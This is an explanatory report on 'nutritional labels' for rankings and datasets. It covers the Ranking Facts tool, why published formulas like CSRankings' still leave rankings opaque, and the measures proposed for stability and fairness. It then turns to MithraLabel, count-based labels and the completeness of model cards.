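# Nutritional labels for rankings and algorithms: Ranking Facts and the proposal of Stoyanovich and Howe

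## Why a published formula does not explain a ranking

A nutritional label for a ranking is a short, standard summary of how a ranked list was made and what it contains. It is named after the Nutrition Facts panel on American food packages. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 requires most packaged food to list calories, fat, sodium and other contents in a fixed layout. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, and Ellen P. Goodman, a law professor, proposed something similar for ranking programs in *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers*, published on the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker in August 2016. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018), presented at a database conference, introduced a working web tool called Ranking Facts. Stoyanovich and Bill Howe, who also worked on the tool, extended the idea to datasets and models in a 2019 essay, *Nutritional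 Labels for Data and Models*.

Ranking programs sort people and institutions for purposes such as credit, hiring and college admission. The simplest kind, the score-based ranker, uses a fixed formula to give each item a score and then sorts the items by score. The formula is usually a weighted sum. An item with attributes x₁, x₂ and x₃ (say, test result, years of experience and number of publications) receives the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where the designer chooses each weight w. Many readers see only the top-k, the first k items of the list, such as the top ten.

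### The case for openness alone

A formula of this kind fits on one line, but publishing it with the data does not fully explain the ranking. *GOTO Rankings Considered Helpful* (Berger, Blackburn and colleagues, 2019) recommends that rankings of computer science departments follow criteria from the Computing Research Association: good data, open data, a transparent method and objective measures. It objects to commercial rankings based on reputation surveys, because opinions lag behind events and nobody knows every department well enough to judge it. It also considers implausible a *U.S. News* list that placed King Abdulaziz University fifth in the world in computer science.

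CSRankings, a site that Berger runs, meets those criteria. According to CSRankings' *FAQ Computer Science Rankings*, the site counts papers at leading conferences and splits the credit for each paper evenly among its authors. If a department's adjusted counts in N research areas are c₁ to c_N, its score is a geometric mean, the N-th root of the product (c₁ + 1) × … × (c_N + 1). All code and data are public, so a department that doubts its position can rerun the calculation and either find the mistake or confirm the result. Berger and colleagues accept that people will disagree with the choice of conferences or weights, but those people will at least know which choices they dispute. This is a strong argument for preferring such a ranking to a reputation survey. It does not come from opponents of Ranking Facts, since H. V. Jagadish signed both this article and the paper on Ranking Facts.

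Stoyanovich and Goodman used CSRankings as their example, and acknowledged that it discloses its method and full dataset. They call disclosure of an algorithm's rules syntactic transparency. Many rankers don't provide even that. In a shorter version of the post, Stoyanovich and Goodman mention Google and note that such companies defend secrecy as a protection against manipulation. But their reply to Berger's side concerns the rankers who do disclose. They argue that the people affected need interpretability, the ability to understand an outcome, and that an outcome depends on how the formula and a particular dataset act together. Docampo, Egret and Cram (2022), in *An anatomy of the academic ranking of world universities (Shanghai ranking)*, reach a similar view of that much more famous ranking, whose results they do not find predictable although its primary data are generally accessible.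 The Shanghai ranking publishes its methods only in outline, however, so CSRankings is a harder test of whether disclosure is enough to explain a ranking.

### Four sources of opacity

The post discusses a table of 51 computer science departments in CSRankings order. The table lists each department's average count (the score defined above) and number of faculty, along with two attributes from a US National Research Council assessment: publications per faculty member and students' average score on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. Stoyanovich and Goodman use the table to give four reasons why a ranking stays opaque after its formula is public.

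One reason is that scores are absolute while ranks are relative. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign ranks fifth with a score of 10.5, but a reader can't tell from the formula whether that score is high. Stoyanovich and Goodman concede that open data largely solves this problem, since a reader can look up the other scores.

Near-ties are a bigger problem. In CSRankings, Carnegie Mellon leads the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by a wide margin, 18.3 to 15, but Illinois is fifth with 10.5 and the University of Washington sixth with 10.3. From rank 16 to rank 48, neighbouring scores never differ by more than 0.3 and usually differ by 0.1. Yale, Virginia and Rochester share rank 45 with a score of 1.5, and four departments share rank 48 with 1.4, so a difference of 0.1 separates departments by three places. The numbered list makes all these gaps look the same. CSRankings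 publishes the scores, so a careful reader can see the size of the gaps, but many rankers publish only the order.

The order may also be sensitive to the choice of weights. Stoyanovich and Goodman imagine a score that combines publications per faculty member with GRE results. Many departments have close values on both attributes, and each attribute would order the departments differently, so a slight shift of weight from one to the other would reshuffle the list. Readers cannot see this from the formula or the data without recomputing the ranking under many different weights.

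The remaining source of opacity is that an attribute's weight does not determine its effect on the ranking. In the post's example, a ranker first normalises the attributes (puts them on a common scale) and then weights faculty by 0.2, average count by 0.3 and GRE by 0.5. GRE has the largest weight, but Stoyanovich and Goodman hold that faculty size will separate the top departments from the rest, because it varies widely and correlates with average count, whereas GRE values are so close that they hardly matter.

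### Testing the claim about weights

The post does not specify a method of normalisation, and the ranking depends on which method is used. The following calculation is this report's own and uses the twelve departments listed in the post's main text. MIT has 64 faculty, an average count of 15 and a GRE average of 772. Yale has 18 faculty, an average count of 1.5 and a GRE average of 800.

The simplest method divides each value by the largest in its column (122 faculty, a count of 18.3, a GRE average of 800). MIT then scores 0.2 × 0.525 + 0.3 × 0.820 + 0.5 × 0.965, or about 0.83, and Yale scores about 0.55. The top five departments keep their CSRankings order because GRE averages in the twelve rows range only from 772 to 800. After division they lie between 0.965 and 1, so even with a weight of 0.5 they can change a score by less than 0.02. Faculty size, with a weight of only 0.2, can change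 it by 0.18, which means Stoyanovich and Goodman are right under this method.

Another common method rescales each column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The 28 points between MIT and Yale on the GRE then span the whole scale. MIT, which has the lowest GRE average of the twelve, gets 0 for it and a total score of 0.33, while Yale gets the full 0.5 and a total of 0.51. Illinois, which has the same GRE average as MIT, falls from fifth of the twelve to tenth.

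Using only twelve rows from the two ends of the table exaggerates the reversal. *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers*, a set of slides for a November 2016 talk by Stoyanovich, Miklau and Goodman, gives the range for all the departments, in which the lowest GRE average is 758. With 758 as the minimum, MIT rises to 0.50.

| Method of normalisation | MIT | Yale |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the column's maximum | 0.83 | 0.55 |
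| Rescale to 0–1 over the twelve printed rows | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Rescale to 0–1 over the range of all 51 departments | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Even so, with the same three weights, a department ranked 45th ties with one ranked second. The claim that GRE hardly matters is therefore true under one normalisation but not another. This corrects the example but arguably supports the argument, because a reader who knows only the weights could not tell which ranking to expect.

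An attribute's weight can also differ from its effect when every attribute is already on the same scale. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from Stoyanovich's group, gives an example. Eight applicants have marks for school grades, an admission test and an essay, weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Sorting by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order, though fourth place depends on how a tie is broken. For each of the six highest-ranked applicants, the grades and test marks add up to nine, so these two equally weighted attributes contribute the same amount to each score and only the essay affects the order.

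An attribute can also affect a ranking without appearing in its formula. The CSRankings formula has no term for department size. But when Stoyanovich and colleagues fitted a model to predict its scores from other attributes, the number of faculty had a coefficient of 1.02, and no other attribute had one above about 0.05. They concluded that the site ranks largely by size. The coefficients alone would be weak evidence because they depend on scale, just as weights do. However, the table also shows that the median top-ten department has 55 faculty, compared with 32 for the median department overall, which supports their conclusion.

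Because an attribute's weight does not measure its effect on a ranking, Pliatsika and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the difference an attribute makes over all combinations of the others. Standke, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, apply the same idea to the weights themselves. They find that the result depends on which alternative weights one considers plausible and on which change one cares about, such as a change in the whole order, the membership of the top-k or the position of one item. They prove that exact calculation is intractable in several cases when the number of attributes can grow. It is feasible with a small, fixed number of attributes, and sampling gives good approximations otherwise. The difficulty for most published rankings is therefore deciding which alternative weights and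 which kind of change to consider.

### What opacity costs

One of the four harms Stoyanovich and Goodman list is that people ranked by a program cannot be confident that their position is correct or that they were treated like others in a similar situation. They classify this as a matter of due process and fairness. Publishing the formula helps somewhat, but an applicant who reads that essays have a weight of 0.2 learns little about why she did not get an interview.

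They call another harm hidden normative commitments. Every formula reflects a view of what is good, and the public can only compare that view with its own if it knows which factors the designer chose, why, and whether anyone checked their actual effect. For example, a post on the Communications of the ACM site complains that CSRankings does not count computing education researchers towards their department's quality. CSRankings includes a research area only if at least 50 leading research universities have published at its top conferences in the past ten years. That threshold is a judgement about what deserves to count, and critics can dispute it because it is public. Proponents of labels have no reason to deny this benefit of syntactic transparency.

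The third harm is political, and the post labels it interpretability. Stoyanovich and Goodman argue that when a ranking serves a public function, such as allocating donated organs, its legitimacy depends on whether the public can understand the outcomes. People should at least know how much the result improves on a random order, because otherwise they live under rules that nobody can contest.

Stoyanovich and Goodman suggest that it may be better to group items than to rank them if a formula produces many ties and near-ties, or if small changes alter the order. Ranks 16 to 48 of their own table seem to be an example. They also question whether to use a process that nobody can explain. In the slides, the answer depends on the context, and is probably yes for recommending films and probably no for college admissions. An order can be meaningless even when recomputing it confirms that the program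 followed its formula, which makes this harm the hardest for advocates of openness to address.

### The label of 2016

In their post, Stoyanovich and Goodman ask the reader to imagine that food manufacturers refused to disclose ingredients and left customers to test the products themselves. They want the burden of testing a ranking to fall on its producer. The analogy also fits the distinction between formula and outcome fairly well. A shopper cannot read the amount of salt in a serving from a recipe, but can read it from the nutrition label, which describes the finished product.

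Their hypothetical label, called Ranking Facts like the later tool, addressed a prospective student looking at the 51 departments. It compared the ten highest-ranked departments with the whole list, so that a reader could judge the scores in context:

| Attribute | Top ten: range (median) | All departments: range (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 45–122 (55) | 14–122 (32) |
| Average count | 6–18 (10) | 1–18 (3) |
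| GRE | 772–800 (796) | 758–800 (790) |

A panel on impact showed the formula (sort by average publication count) and noted that the score correlates with faculty size. A small graph plotted score against position, with a note that the order was stable for the top ten and unstable for later ranks. The label therefore covered relative position, the effect of attributes and near-ties. It left out sensitivity to the choice of weights because Stoyanovich and Goodman considered how to measure and present it an open technical problem.

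In *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018) define the stability of a ranking as the share of all possible weightings that produce exactly that order. They applied this measure to CSMetrics, the other open ranking that Berger and colleagues recommend, which combines measured and predicted citations using a single weight between 0 and 1. Varying that weight produces 336 different orders of the top 100 departments. A weight of 0.3 puts Cornell eleventh, in an order that only 0.3% of the possible weights produce. The most stable order, which 2% of the weights produce, puts Cornell tenth.

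These figures look damning partly because the definition counts even a swap between ranks 99 and 100 as a different ranking. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, therefore give partial credit to orders that resemble the original. They took 500 universities from the QS world ranking, weighted six attributes equally and then varied the weights slightly about a million times. Only 7% of the variations kept exactly the same top 100, but on average about 98 of the original 100 universities stayed in it. A student choosing among the hundred can therefore rely on such a list much more than the 7% suggests. The choice of weights may still determine whether a university close to the cut-off, as Cornell was in the other example, makes the list.

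## What Ranking Facts shows and how it computes it

The 2016 label was a mock-up for a single ranking. By 2018, Ranking Facts could generate a label for any suitable table. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the user picks a prepared dataset or uploads a table with no missing values. She then selects a ready-made ranking method or designs a score-based ranker. To design one, she decides whether the tool should normalise the attributes, looks at histograms of their values, and picks and weights at least one numerical attribute. She must also choose at least one sensitive attribute, such as gender, which the label uses to check how groups are treated. The 2018 version accepts only sensitive attributes with two values. After previewing the ranking, she adjusts the formula or generates the label.

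The demonstration offered three datasets. The first was the table of computer science departments. The second, which the news organisation ProPublica collected while investigating racial bias, covers 6,889 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The third, German Credit, holds demographic and financial information on 1,000 people. Slides for the Center for Data Science's *Responsible Data Science Lab 12* describe the tool as meant for rule-based rankers, not machine learning. This matters for the COMPAS data because if a user sorts people by their COMPAS score, the label can report that the ranking uses this score but not how COMPAS calculated it.

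Yang and colleagues count six widgets, or panels, each with a summary and a detailed view. Their text describes only five: Recipe, Ingredients, Stability, Fairness and Diversity. *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, a blog post by Stoyanovich and Howe from the same year, lists the same five.

### Recipe and Ingredients

The Recipe lists the attributes in the formula and their weights, which a publicly disclosed formula already gives. Like the 2016 label, its detailed view compares each attribute's range and median in the top ten with its range and median overall.

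The tool lets the user skip normalisation, which changes the comparison of MIT and Yale again. With the 2016 post's three weights applied to the raw data, MIT scores 0.2 × 64 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 772 = 403.3 and Yale scores 0.2 × 18 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 800 = 404.05, so Yale ranks higher. Yang and colleagues do not mention this choice as part of the Recipe. A label without it could show identical weights for two quite different rankings.

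The Ingredients widget lists the attributes most strongly associated with a high rank, whether or not the formula contains them. Yang and colleagues suggest fitting a linear model to the results and listing the attributes with the largest learned weights, though they allow other methods. In their demonstration, the Recipe included GRE, but GRE did not correlate with the ranked outcome.

Learned weights depend on the scale of the attributes, just as chosen ones do. In the 2016 model of CSRankings from Stoyanovich and colleagues, the number of faculty had a coefficient of 1.0239 and GRE had one of 0.0038. Multiplying each coefficient by its attribute's range gives a fairer comparison. GRE averages span 42 points, so GRE can change the score by at most 0.16. Faculty numbers span 108, which would change it by about 111. But the scores in the 2016 table span only about 17, so the model must have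 used a different scale for the faculty numbers or for the scores, and the slides do not give it. If only the faculty numbers had been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, faculty size would have about six times the effect of GRE instead of about 700 times. Faculty size would still come first, but a widget that ranks ingredients by importance should at least put them on a common scale.

Even with that correction, a single list of ingredients describes the ranking as a whole and may not fit any particular item. Pliatsika and colleagues criticize the Recipe and Ingredients widgets for this, and the 2025 version of their ShaRP method explains individual positions instead. In their CSRankings data, for example, Texas A&M ranks 34th of 189 departments, about 61 places above the middle of the list at position 94.5. ShaRP divides those places among the four research areas in the formula: 20.8 for systems,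 19.5 for artificial intelligence, 18.7 for interdisciplinary research and 2.0 for theory.

The same calculation for the department's score gives a different order, in which interdisciplinary research comes first and theory lowers the score. The two orders differ because a higher score improves a department's rank only if the department overtakes a competitor. The department would therefore get different advice for improving its score than for improving its rank. Importance also varies along the list, with systems mattering most in the top fifth and artificial intelligence becoming more important further down. An Ingredients widget could show this by giving separate lists for the top and the middle of the ranking.

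### Stability

The Stability widget is meant to show whether slight changes to the data or the weights would reorder the list. Its detailed view plots the scores by rank and fits one straight line to the top ten and another to the whole list. In the demonstration, a line that falls by 0.25 points or less per position counts as unstable, because such a gentle slope suggests many near-ties.

The trouble is that the slope depends on the units of the score. Multiplying every score by ten makes the line ten times as steep without changing the order or the relative size of any gap. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, print the scores of the top ten departments in a later CSRankings dataset. They fall from 19.53 for Carnegie Mellon to 10.66 for Cornell. Fitting a least-squares line to these figures and applying the threshold gives the following results:

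| Scores used | Fall per position | Result at a threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–10, as printed | 0.76 | Stable |
| Ranks 1–10, divided by the highest score | 0.04 | Unstable |
| Ranks 5–10 only, as printed | 0.21 | Unstable |

The second row describes the same ranking as the first. No top ten with scores between 0 and 1 could count as stable, because even the steepest possible line, which comes from five scores of 1 followed by five scores of 0, falls by only 0.15 per position. Such scores are common because they result whenever a designer rescales the attributes to run from 0 to 1 and chooses weights that add up to 1.

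The threshold is also hard to meet for long lists. The line fitted to a whole list passes only if the scores span at least about a sixth as many points as there are items, or roughly 167 points for the 1,000 people in German Credit. The tool could avoid these problems by rescaling the scores before it fits the line, but Yang and colleagues mention no such step. Without it, a threshold of 0.25 means different things for different rankings.

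The last row of the table shows a different weakness, which is that a single slope can hide near-ties. Carnegie Mellon's large lead makes the line for the top ten steep, although the departments from fifth place down are close together. Georgia Tech is fifth with 11.58 and Stanford sixth with 11.56.

Later work replaces the slope with measures that do not depend on the units of the score. Asudeh and colleagues measure the share of all possible weightings that produce a given order. They treat each weighting as a direction in space, because only the proportions between the weights affect the order. The order changes only at directions where two items tie, and these directions divide the space into regions with one order each. Their example of five job candidates scored on aptitude and experience has 11 regions, so only 11 of the 120 conceivable orders can occur.

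The designer can also limit the search to weights she finds acceptable. An employer might want aptitude to count about twice as much as experience, accept a ratio within 20% of that, and choose the most stable order in this range. Guan, Asudeh and colleagues built MithraRanking, a system that looks for acceptable weights that make a ranking more stable and fairer. Yang and colleagues had planned a related addition to Ranking Facts that would suggest formulas to improve fairness and diversity.

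These methods deal with changes to the weights. Asudeh and colleagues set aside small changes to the data, arguing that these mostly swap items that are effectively tied. A reader of the label still needs to know which items those are, and Campbell and Moskovitch measure this. For each item, the user specifies how much its attributes could reasonably vary and how many positions, k, she would tolerate it moving. A change counts as safe if neither it nor any smaller change moves the item by more than k positions. The item's local stability is the share of reasonable changes that are safe. Calculating this share exactly is intractable in general, so Campbell and Moskovitch estimate it by sampling.

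Campbell and Moskovitch allowed each department in their CSRankings data to gain or lose about four adjusted publications in artificial intelligence and about one in each other area. No such change moved Carnegie Mellon from first place or Illinois from second. Stanford almost never kept exactly sixth place, with a local stability of 0.000007, but its stability was 0.29 when it could move by one position and 0.83 when it could move by two. All of the top ten stayed within five positions of where they started. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because they varied each department while holding the others fixed. Still, a label that showed ranks five to eight as roughly equal would be more useful to a student than the word "stable" or "unstable" for the whole top ten.

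### Diversity

The Diversity widget uses pie charts to compare the share of each category in the top ten with its share in the whole list. It can show several attributes at once, and it updates when the user changes the weights. For the departments, Yang and colleagues chose size and region. The charts showed that every department in the top ten was large.

This widget uses no model or threshold, so there is little in it to dispute. It doesn't show whether a difference between the two charts could easily be due to chance, which the Fairness widget is meant to determine.

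### Fairness

The Fairness widget checks a ranking for statistical parity with respect to a chosen group, called the protected group. Statistical parity means that the group's share of the good positions matches its share of the whole list. In the demonstration, Yang and colleagues divided the departments into large and small and tested each group. The summary shows a "fair" or "unfair" result from each of three statistical tests, and the detailed view gives the calculations.

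The proportion test checks whether a group's share of the top-k differs from its share of all candidates by more than chance would explain. If half of all applicants are women, for example, about half of those invited to interview should be women. The test ignores order within the top-k, so three women among ten people count the same in the first three places as in the last three.

The pairwise measure concerns the probability that a member of the protected group ranks above a non-member. Yang and colleagues give no formula for it because the measure was still in a working paper. A natural way to estimate it is to compare every member with every non-member and count how often the member ranks higher, which should be about half the time if group membership makes no difference.

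The remaining test, FA\*IR, does take account of order. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) based it on Yang and Stoyanovich's earlier model of how a fair ranking could arise. The model fills the list from the top by tossing a biased coin for each position. With probability p the position goes to the best remaining member of the protected group, and otherwise to the best remaining person outside it. The number of protected people in the first k positions then follows a binomial distribution. FA\*IR calculates the probability that the coin would produce no more protected people than the actual list contains. If this probability is at or below a significance level, which Zehlike and colleagues set at 0.1, the list fails. FA\*IR runs this test on the first position, the first two, the first three and so on, and a ranking must pass every time.

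Suppose the protected group makes up half of the list. The probability that none of its members appears in the first three positions is 0.5³, or 0.125, which is acceptable. For the first four positions it is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, which is too low, so at least one of the four must be protected. Continuing in this way gives the following minimums:

| First positions | Minimum from the protected group | Probability of having fewer |
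|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.063 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.090 |

A top ten with protected people only in positions eight, nine and ten therefore fails at position four, although its total of three would be enough. On XING, a job site, Zehlike and colleagues found that searches for economists and for copywriters each returned one woman in the first ten results, ranked first among the economists and seventh among the copywriters. With a target share of 0.4, the list of copywriters fails at position five and the list of economists only at position nine.

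Each time the test is repeated, a fair ranking has another chance to fail. With the minimums in the table, a list produced by tossing a fair coin fails somewhere in the top ten about 13% of the time, rather than the intended 10%. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by using a stricter significance level for each test. For a group with a share of one half, the level is 0.0313 when the list has 40 positions and 0.0096 when it has 1,000. For some short lists, no level gives exactly the intended error rate, because the minimums are whole numbers and the rate changes in jumps.

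The test has much less power when the protected group is small. If the group makes up a fifth of the list, chance alone would leave it out of the top ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. This is above the test's threshold of 0.1, so FA\*IR requires no protected people in the top ten. Every top ten passes, even one from an employer who deliberately excludes the group. The correction for repeated tests makes the requirement even more lenient. If the group makes up a tenth of the list, the test requires no protected people until rank 22. Many of the minorities that a fairness check is supposed to protect are about this size, and the test can't detect their exclusion from a top ten.

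A better model of chance helps when the pool is small. The coin keeps the same probability throughout, but in a real list each person placed leaves fewer to choose from. In *hyperFA\*IR*, Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) therefore use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a pool without putting anyone back. They note that the two models diverge once the selection exceeds about a tenth of the pool. A top ten from some 50 departments is about a fifth of the pool. If 10 of 50 items are protected, the probability that a random top ten contains none of them is about 0.083, compared with 0.107 for the coin, so a top ten without protected items now fails the test at the 0.1 level. In a pool of 1,000 people with the same proportions, the probability is about 0.106, and such a top ten still passes.

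The tests also rely on a judgement about what the right share is. In FA\*IR, the user sets the target, and Zehlike and colleagues mention legal and policy targets such as the 40% minimum for women among political candidates in larger Spanish voting districts. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), FA\*IR then assumes that differences in scores between groups are an artefact of the groups' different circumstances. That assumption is often reasonable for gender in hiring but harder to defend for department size. If half the departments were small, a top ten of only large ones would fail at position four. But a large department may publish more simply because it employs more people, and a significance test cannot determine whether the ranking formula should reward that.

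An "unfair" result therefore does not show that anyone was treated wrongly, and a "fair" result means only that the test found no significant departure from the chosen share. A careful reader can learn this from the detailed view, but the summary shows only the word "fair" or "unfair". Yang and colleagues do not report studying how readers understood it.

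## Labels for data and models, computed or written by hand

Ranking Facts describes a ranker's output, while the 2019 essay *Nutritional Labels for Data and Models* also considers the inputs. It argues that high-stakes decisions often rely on models with hidden assumptions and on datasets taken out of their original context. People therefore need to judge fitness for use, meaning whether a dataset or model suits their task. The essay proposes labels to help them do this, and says that software should derive the labels automatically or semi-automatically as part of the process that produces the data or model.

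The timing of a label matters because a finished table doesn't show much of how it was made. If a program deletes every record with a missing income, the remaining table looks complete, and no analysis of it can recover how many people the program removed or who they were. A label generated while the program ran could include both facts.

### Seven properties of a label

Database researchers have spent decades on metadata (data about data) and on provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to them. Stoyanovich and Howe acknowledged this work in their 2018 post and listed seven properties that distinguish a nutritional label from more general metadata:

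| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Comprehensible | A short, clear summary instead of a full history of every processing step |
| Consultative | Information that readers can act on |
| Comparable | A standard that lets readers compare related products |
| Concrete | More than general statements about the source of the data |
| Computable | A machine-readable form, so that software can find data or warn of misuse |
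| Composable | A way to combine labels when someone combines datasets |
| Concomitant | A label that travels with the data and changes as the data change |

The first four properties mainly serve human readers, and the other three serve automated pipelines, in which one program passes data to the next. Some of these properties distinguish a label less well than others, since most metadata are already machine-readable and a provenance record can also travel with a dataset. The clearest difference is that a provenance record is meant to be complete, whereas a label leaves out most of the history and keeps what is relevant to a decision.

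One of the post's examples is a project with the Gates Foundation on services for homeless families. Stoyanovich and Howe were combining records from several government agencies and non-profits, and using machine learning to recommend services to particular families. A family and its caseworker need to know the reasons for a recommendation to decide whether to follow it. Income, health or substance abuse may have influenced it, but only the family knows whether the information on file is reliable. If a label lists these factors, the family can catch errors that no program could find in the data.

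Combining records from several agencies also shows why labels need to be composable. Suppose two agencies each hold records on 500 people, including 100 from one minority group. An analyst joins the files and keeps only the records that match. Matches are found for 300 of the 400 people outside the group but only 10 of the 100 in it, perhaps because clerks spelled their names differently.

| Records | Others | Group | Group's share |
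|---|---|---|---|
| Each agency's file | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| People in both files | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| People in either file | 500 | 190 | 28% |

Both agencies' labels show a share of 20%, and neither shows that the join will reduce it to 3%. Keeping everyone from both files and removing duplicates raises the share instead. These results can't be calculated from the two original labels, because the labels don't show which people are in both files. The software that joins the files has to compute a new label from the joined records, so composable labels depend on the requirement that software update the label at each step.

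This solution isn't always available. The law forbids health, justice and housing agencies to pool all their data, so for the opioid epidemic the post suggests that they share labels describing how they allocate beds and other resources. Nobody can then compute a label for the joined records, and a group missing from the overlap would remain hidden.

### MithraLabel and the choice of widgets

*MithraLabel* (2019), by Sun, Asudeh and colleagues including Howe, Stoyanovich and Jagadish, applied the nutritional label to datasets. The user selects a dataset, its sensitive attributes and a task, which can be ranking, classification, prediction or clustering. The system can then draw on eleven widgets. Five show general information, the distribution of values, missing values, outliers and a summary table. Four show possible signs of bias, such as a correlation between race and the outcome. The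 other two cover diversity and combinations of attributes that have too few records.

Showing all eleven widgets would overwhelm the reader, so Sun and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem: find the set of widgets that adds the most information and fits the available space. Because widgets overlap, the information each one adds depends on which others are present. Sun and colleagues state that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, but they leave the proof to a longer paper.

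The theorem is only a minor obstacle for a system this small, because eleven widgets allow only 2,048 selections and a computer could check them all in an instant. It is harder to determine the profits, which are unknown. MithraLabel estimates them from users' choices and simplifies the problem by assuming that all widgets have the same cost and do not overlap. When a user builds or adjusts a label of k widgets, each widget earns a credit of 1/k for that task. The system then recommends the widgets with the most credit. Graduate students in the lab supplied the first choices.

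Dividing the credit is sensible, since someone who picks only two widgets probably values each more than someone who picks ten. But the total still measures popularity. Sun and colleagues assume that most data scientists choose rationally and so select informative widgets more often. A widget that few users understand could be the most informative for a task and still earn little credit. The rule can also reinforce the system's own recommendations. If the system proposes three widgets and the user replaces one, the two she left alone each gain a third of a point, whether or not she looked at them.

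MithraLabel ignores overlap between widgets, so it can produce a poor label even when the credits are accurate. Suppose two widgets are worth 10 and 9 points but largely repeat each other, so together they are worth only 11. A third, on a different subject, is worth 5. MithraLabel would choose the first two for a two-widget label, although the first and third together would be worth 15.

Labels that vary by task are also harder to compare, and comparability is one of the seven properties. An analyst who wants to rank people and another who wants to predict an outcome may see different facts about the same dataset. Shoppers can compare cereals because every packet lists the same nutrients. Starting every label with the same few widgets, then adding others chosen for the task, would preserve some of this comparability.

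### What a program cannot find in a table

Other researchers proposed documentation that people would mostly write by hand. A datasheet explains why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they recommend. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, evaluation and limitations. The Dataset Nutrition Label, from a team at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab, uses the same metaphor as Ranking Facts. Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish (2020), in *Responsible Data Management*, object that all three rely on manual annotation. This is slightly unfair to the Dataset Nutrition Label, since statistical software generated parts of its 2018 prototype. However, Consumer Reports describes a later version that includes information a person would have to supply, such as high-risk uses and whether the data have undergone ethical review.

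The best argument for written documentation is that purpose, consent and context are not in the table. For example, two tables of medical records could be identical even though the patients agreed to share one and someone copied the other without permission. Any program that works from the table alone must give both the same label, although a researcher should use only the first.

Stoyanovich and colleagues accept much of this. They compare data to a reflection in a mirror, which cannot by itself show whether the mirror or the world is distorted. For example, average scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, differ between racial groups. Whether someone sees this as bias in the data depends on whether they think the test measures academic potential or largely reflects access to preparation courses, and the scores alone can't show which is true. The same limit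 applies to MithraLabel's own example, the use of prior arrests to predict reoffending. A widget can show that African Americans have more recorded arrests, but a reader needs outside knowledge to attribute part of the difference to policing.

Generating the label while processing the data helps only in part. A pipeline can log its own deletions and joins, but people usually give or refuse consent before the software runs. The 2019 essay allows for semi-automatic labels, so a person could fill in fields such as consent. The dispute is then mainly about how much to leave to people, who may write little or nothing.

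### Labels made of pattern counts

Two Michigan computer scientists, Moskovitch and Jagadish (2020), wanted to produce labels without any human author. In *COUNTATA*, they complain that people fill in existing labels by hand, or that automation beyond the simplest properties is at most an aspiration. They direct this criticism at MithraLabel and Ranking Facts as well as datasheets and model cards. That seems too harsh on MithraLabel and Ranking Facts, both of which Jagadish helped to create, because these tools compute their widgets. The criticism fits MithraLabel's selection of widgets better, since that depends on what users click.

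Their alternative counts patterns, which are combinations of values such as "female and Hispanic". A label can't list every combination, because a dataset with n yes-or-no attributes has 2ⁿ of them. It therefore stores the count of each single value, plus the counts of all combinations of a few chosen attributes. It estimates the other counts by assuming that the remaining attributes are independent.

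Their small example has 18 people, half of them women. Six people are married and aged 20–39. With a label that stores combinations of age and marital status, the estimated number of married women in this age group is 6 × 9/18 = 3, which is correct. With a label that stores gender and age instead, the estimate is based on the six women aged 20–39 and the third of all 18 people who are married, which gives 6 × 6/18 = 2. The software looks for the attributes that give the smallest maximum error within the space available. Finding the best set is again intractable in general, so Moskovitch and Jagadish use a faster, rule-of-thumb search. Unlike MithraLabel, their system can measure the quality of a label directly from the data.

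*Patterns Count-Based Labels for Datasets* (2020) includes a count-based label for 60,843 COMPAS records. Women account for 13,329 of these and Hispanic people for 8,742. If gender and race were independent, about 1,915 records would concern Hispanic women, but the label shows 1,731, or 10% fewer. Moskovitch and Jagadish note that COMPAS has a very high error rate for Hispanic women, and they think a judge sentencing a Hispanic woman should know how few such records the data contain. The label can also be used to estimate the size of rarer groups. Only 390 records concern widowed people, which suggests about 11 records of widowed Hispanic women. The label's maximum error is 3,133 records, so this estimate could be far off in relative terms, but an analyst can still see from it that the group is tiny.

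Every count of records in the label is three times the number of assessments, because ProPublica's raw file has three rows for each COMPAS assessment, one each for the risk of violence, reoffending and failing to appear in court. The 1,731 records of Hispanic women therefore represent 577 assessments, and the estimate of 11 represents about four. The percentages are still correct, but an analyst who requires a minimum number of people per group could overcount them by a factor of three. The software counted the rows accurately, but a reader also needs a description of what each row represents, of the kind a datasheet provides.

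### How complete documentation is in practice

Evidence on written documentation comes mostly from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and describe them in model cards. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words. When developers adapted an existing model, the new card was on average about half as long as the original. About 30% of adapted models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", probably because software for adapting models inserts it. The share of machine-written cards may be higher, since chatbot text need not contain either phrase.

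The gaps in the cards tend to be in the parts that need human judgement. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while over 80% omitted interpretability. Software could supply much of the technical information that the cards already contain. This weakens the case for relying on people to write them, because people often omit the information that software can't supply.

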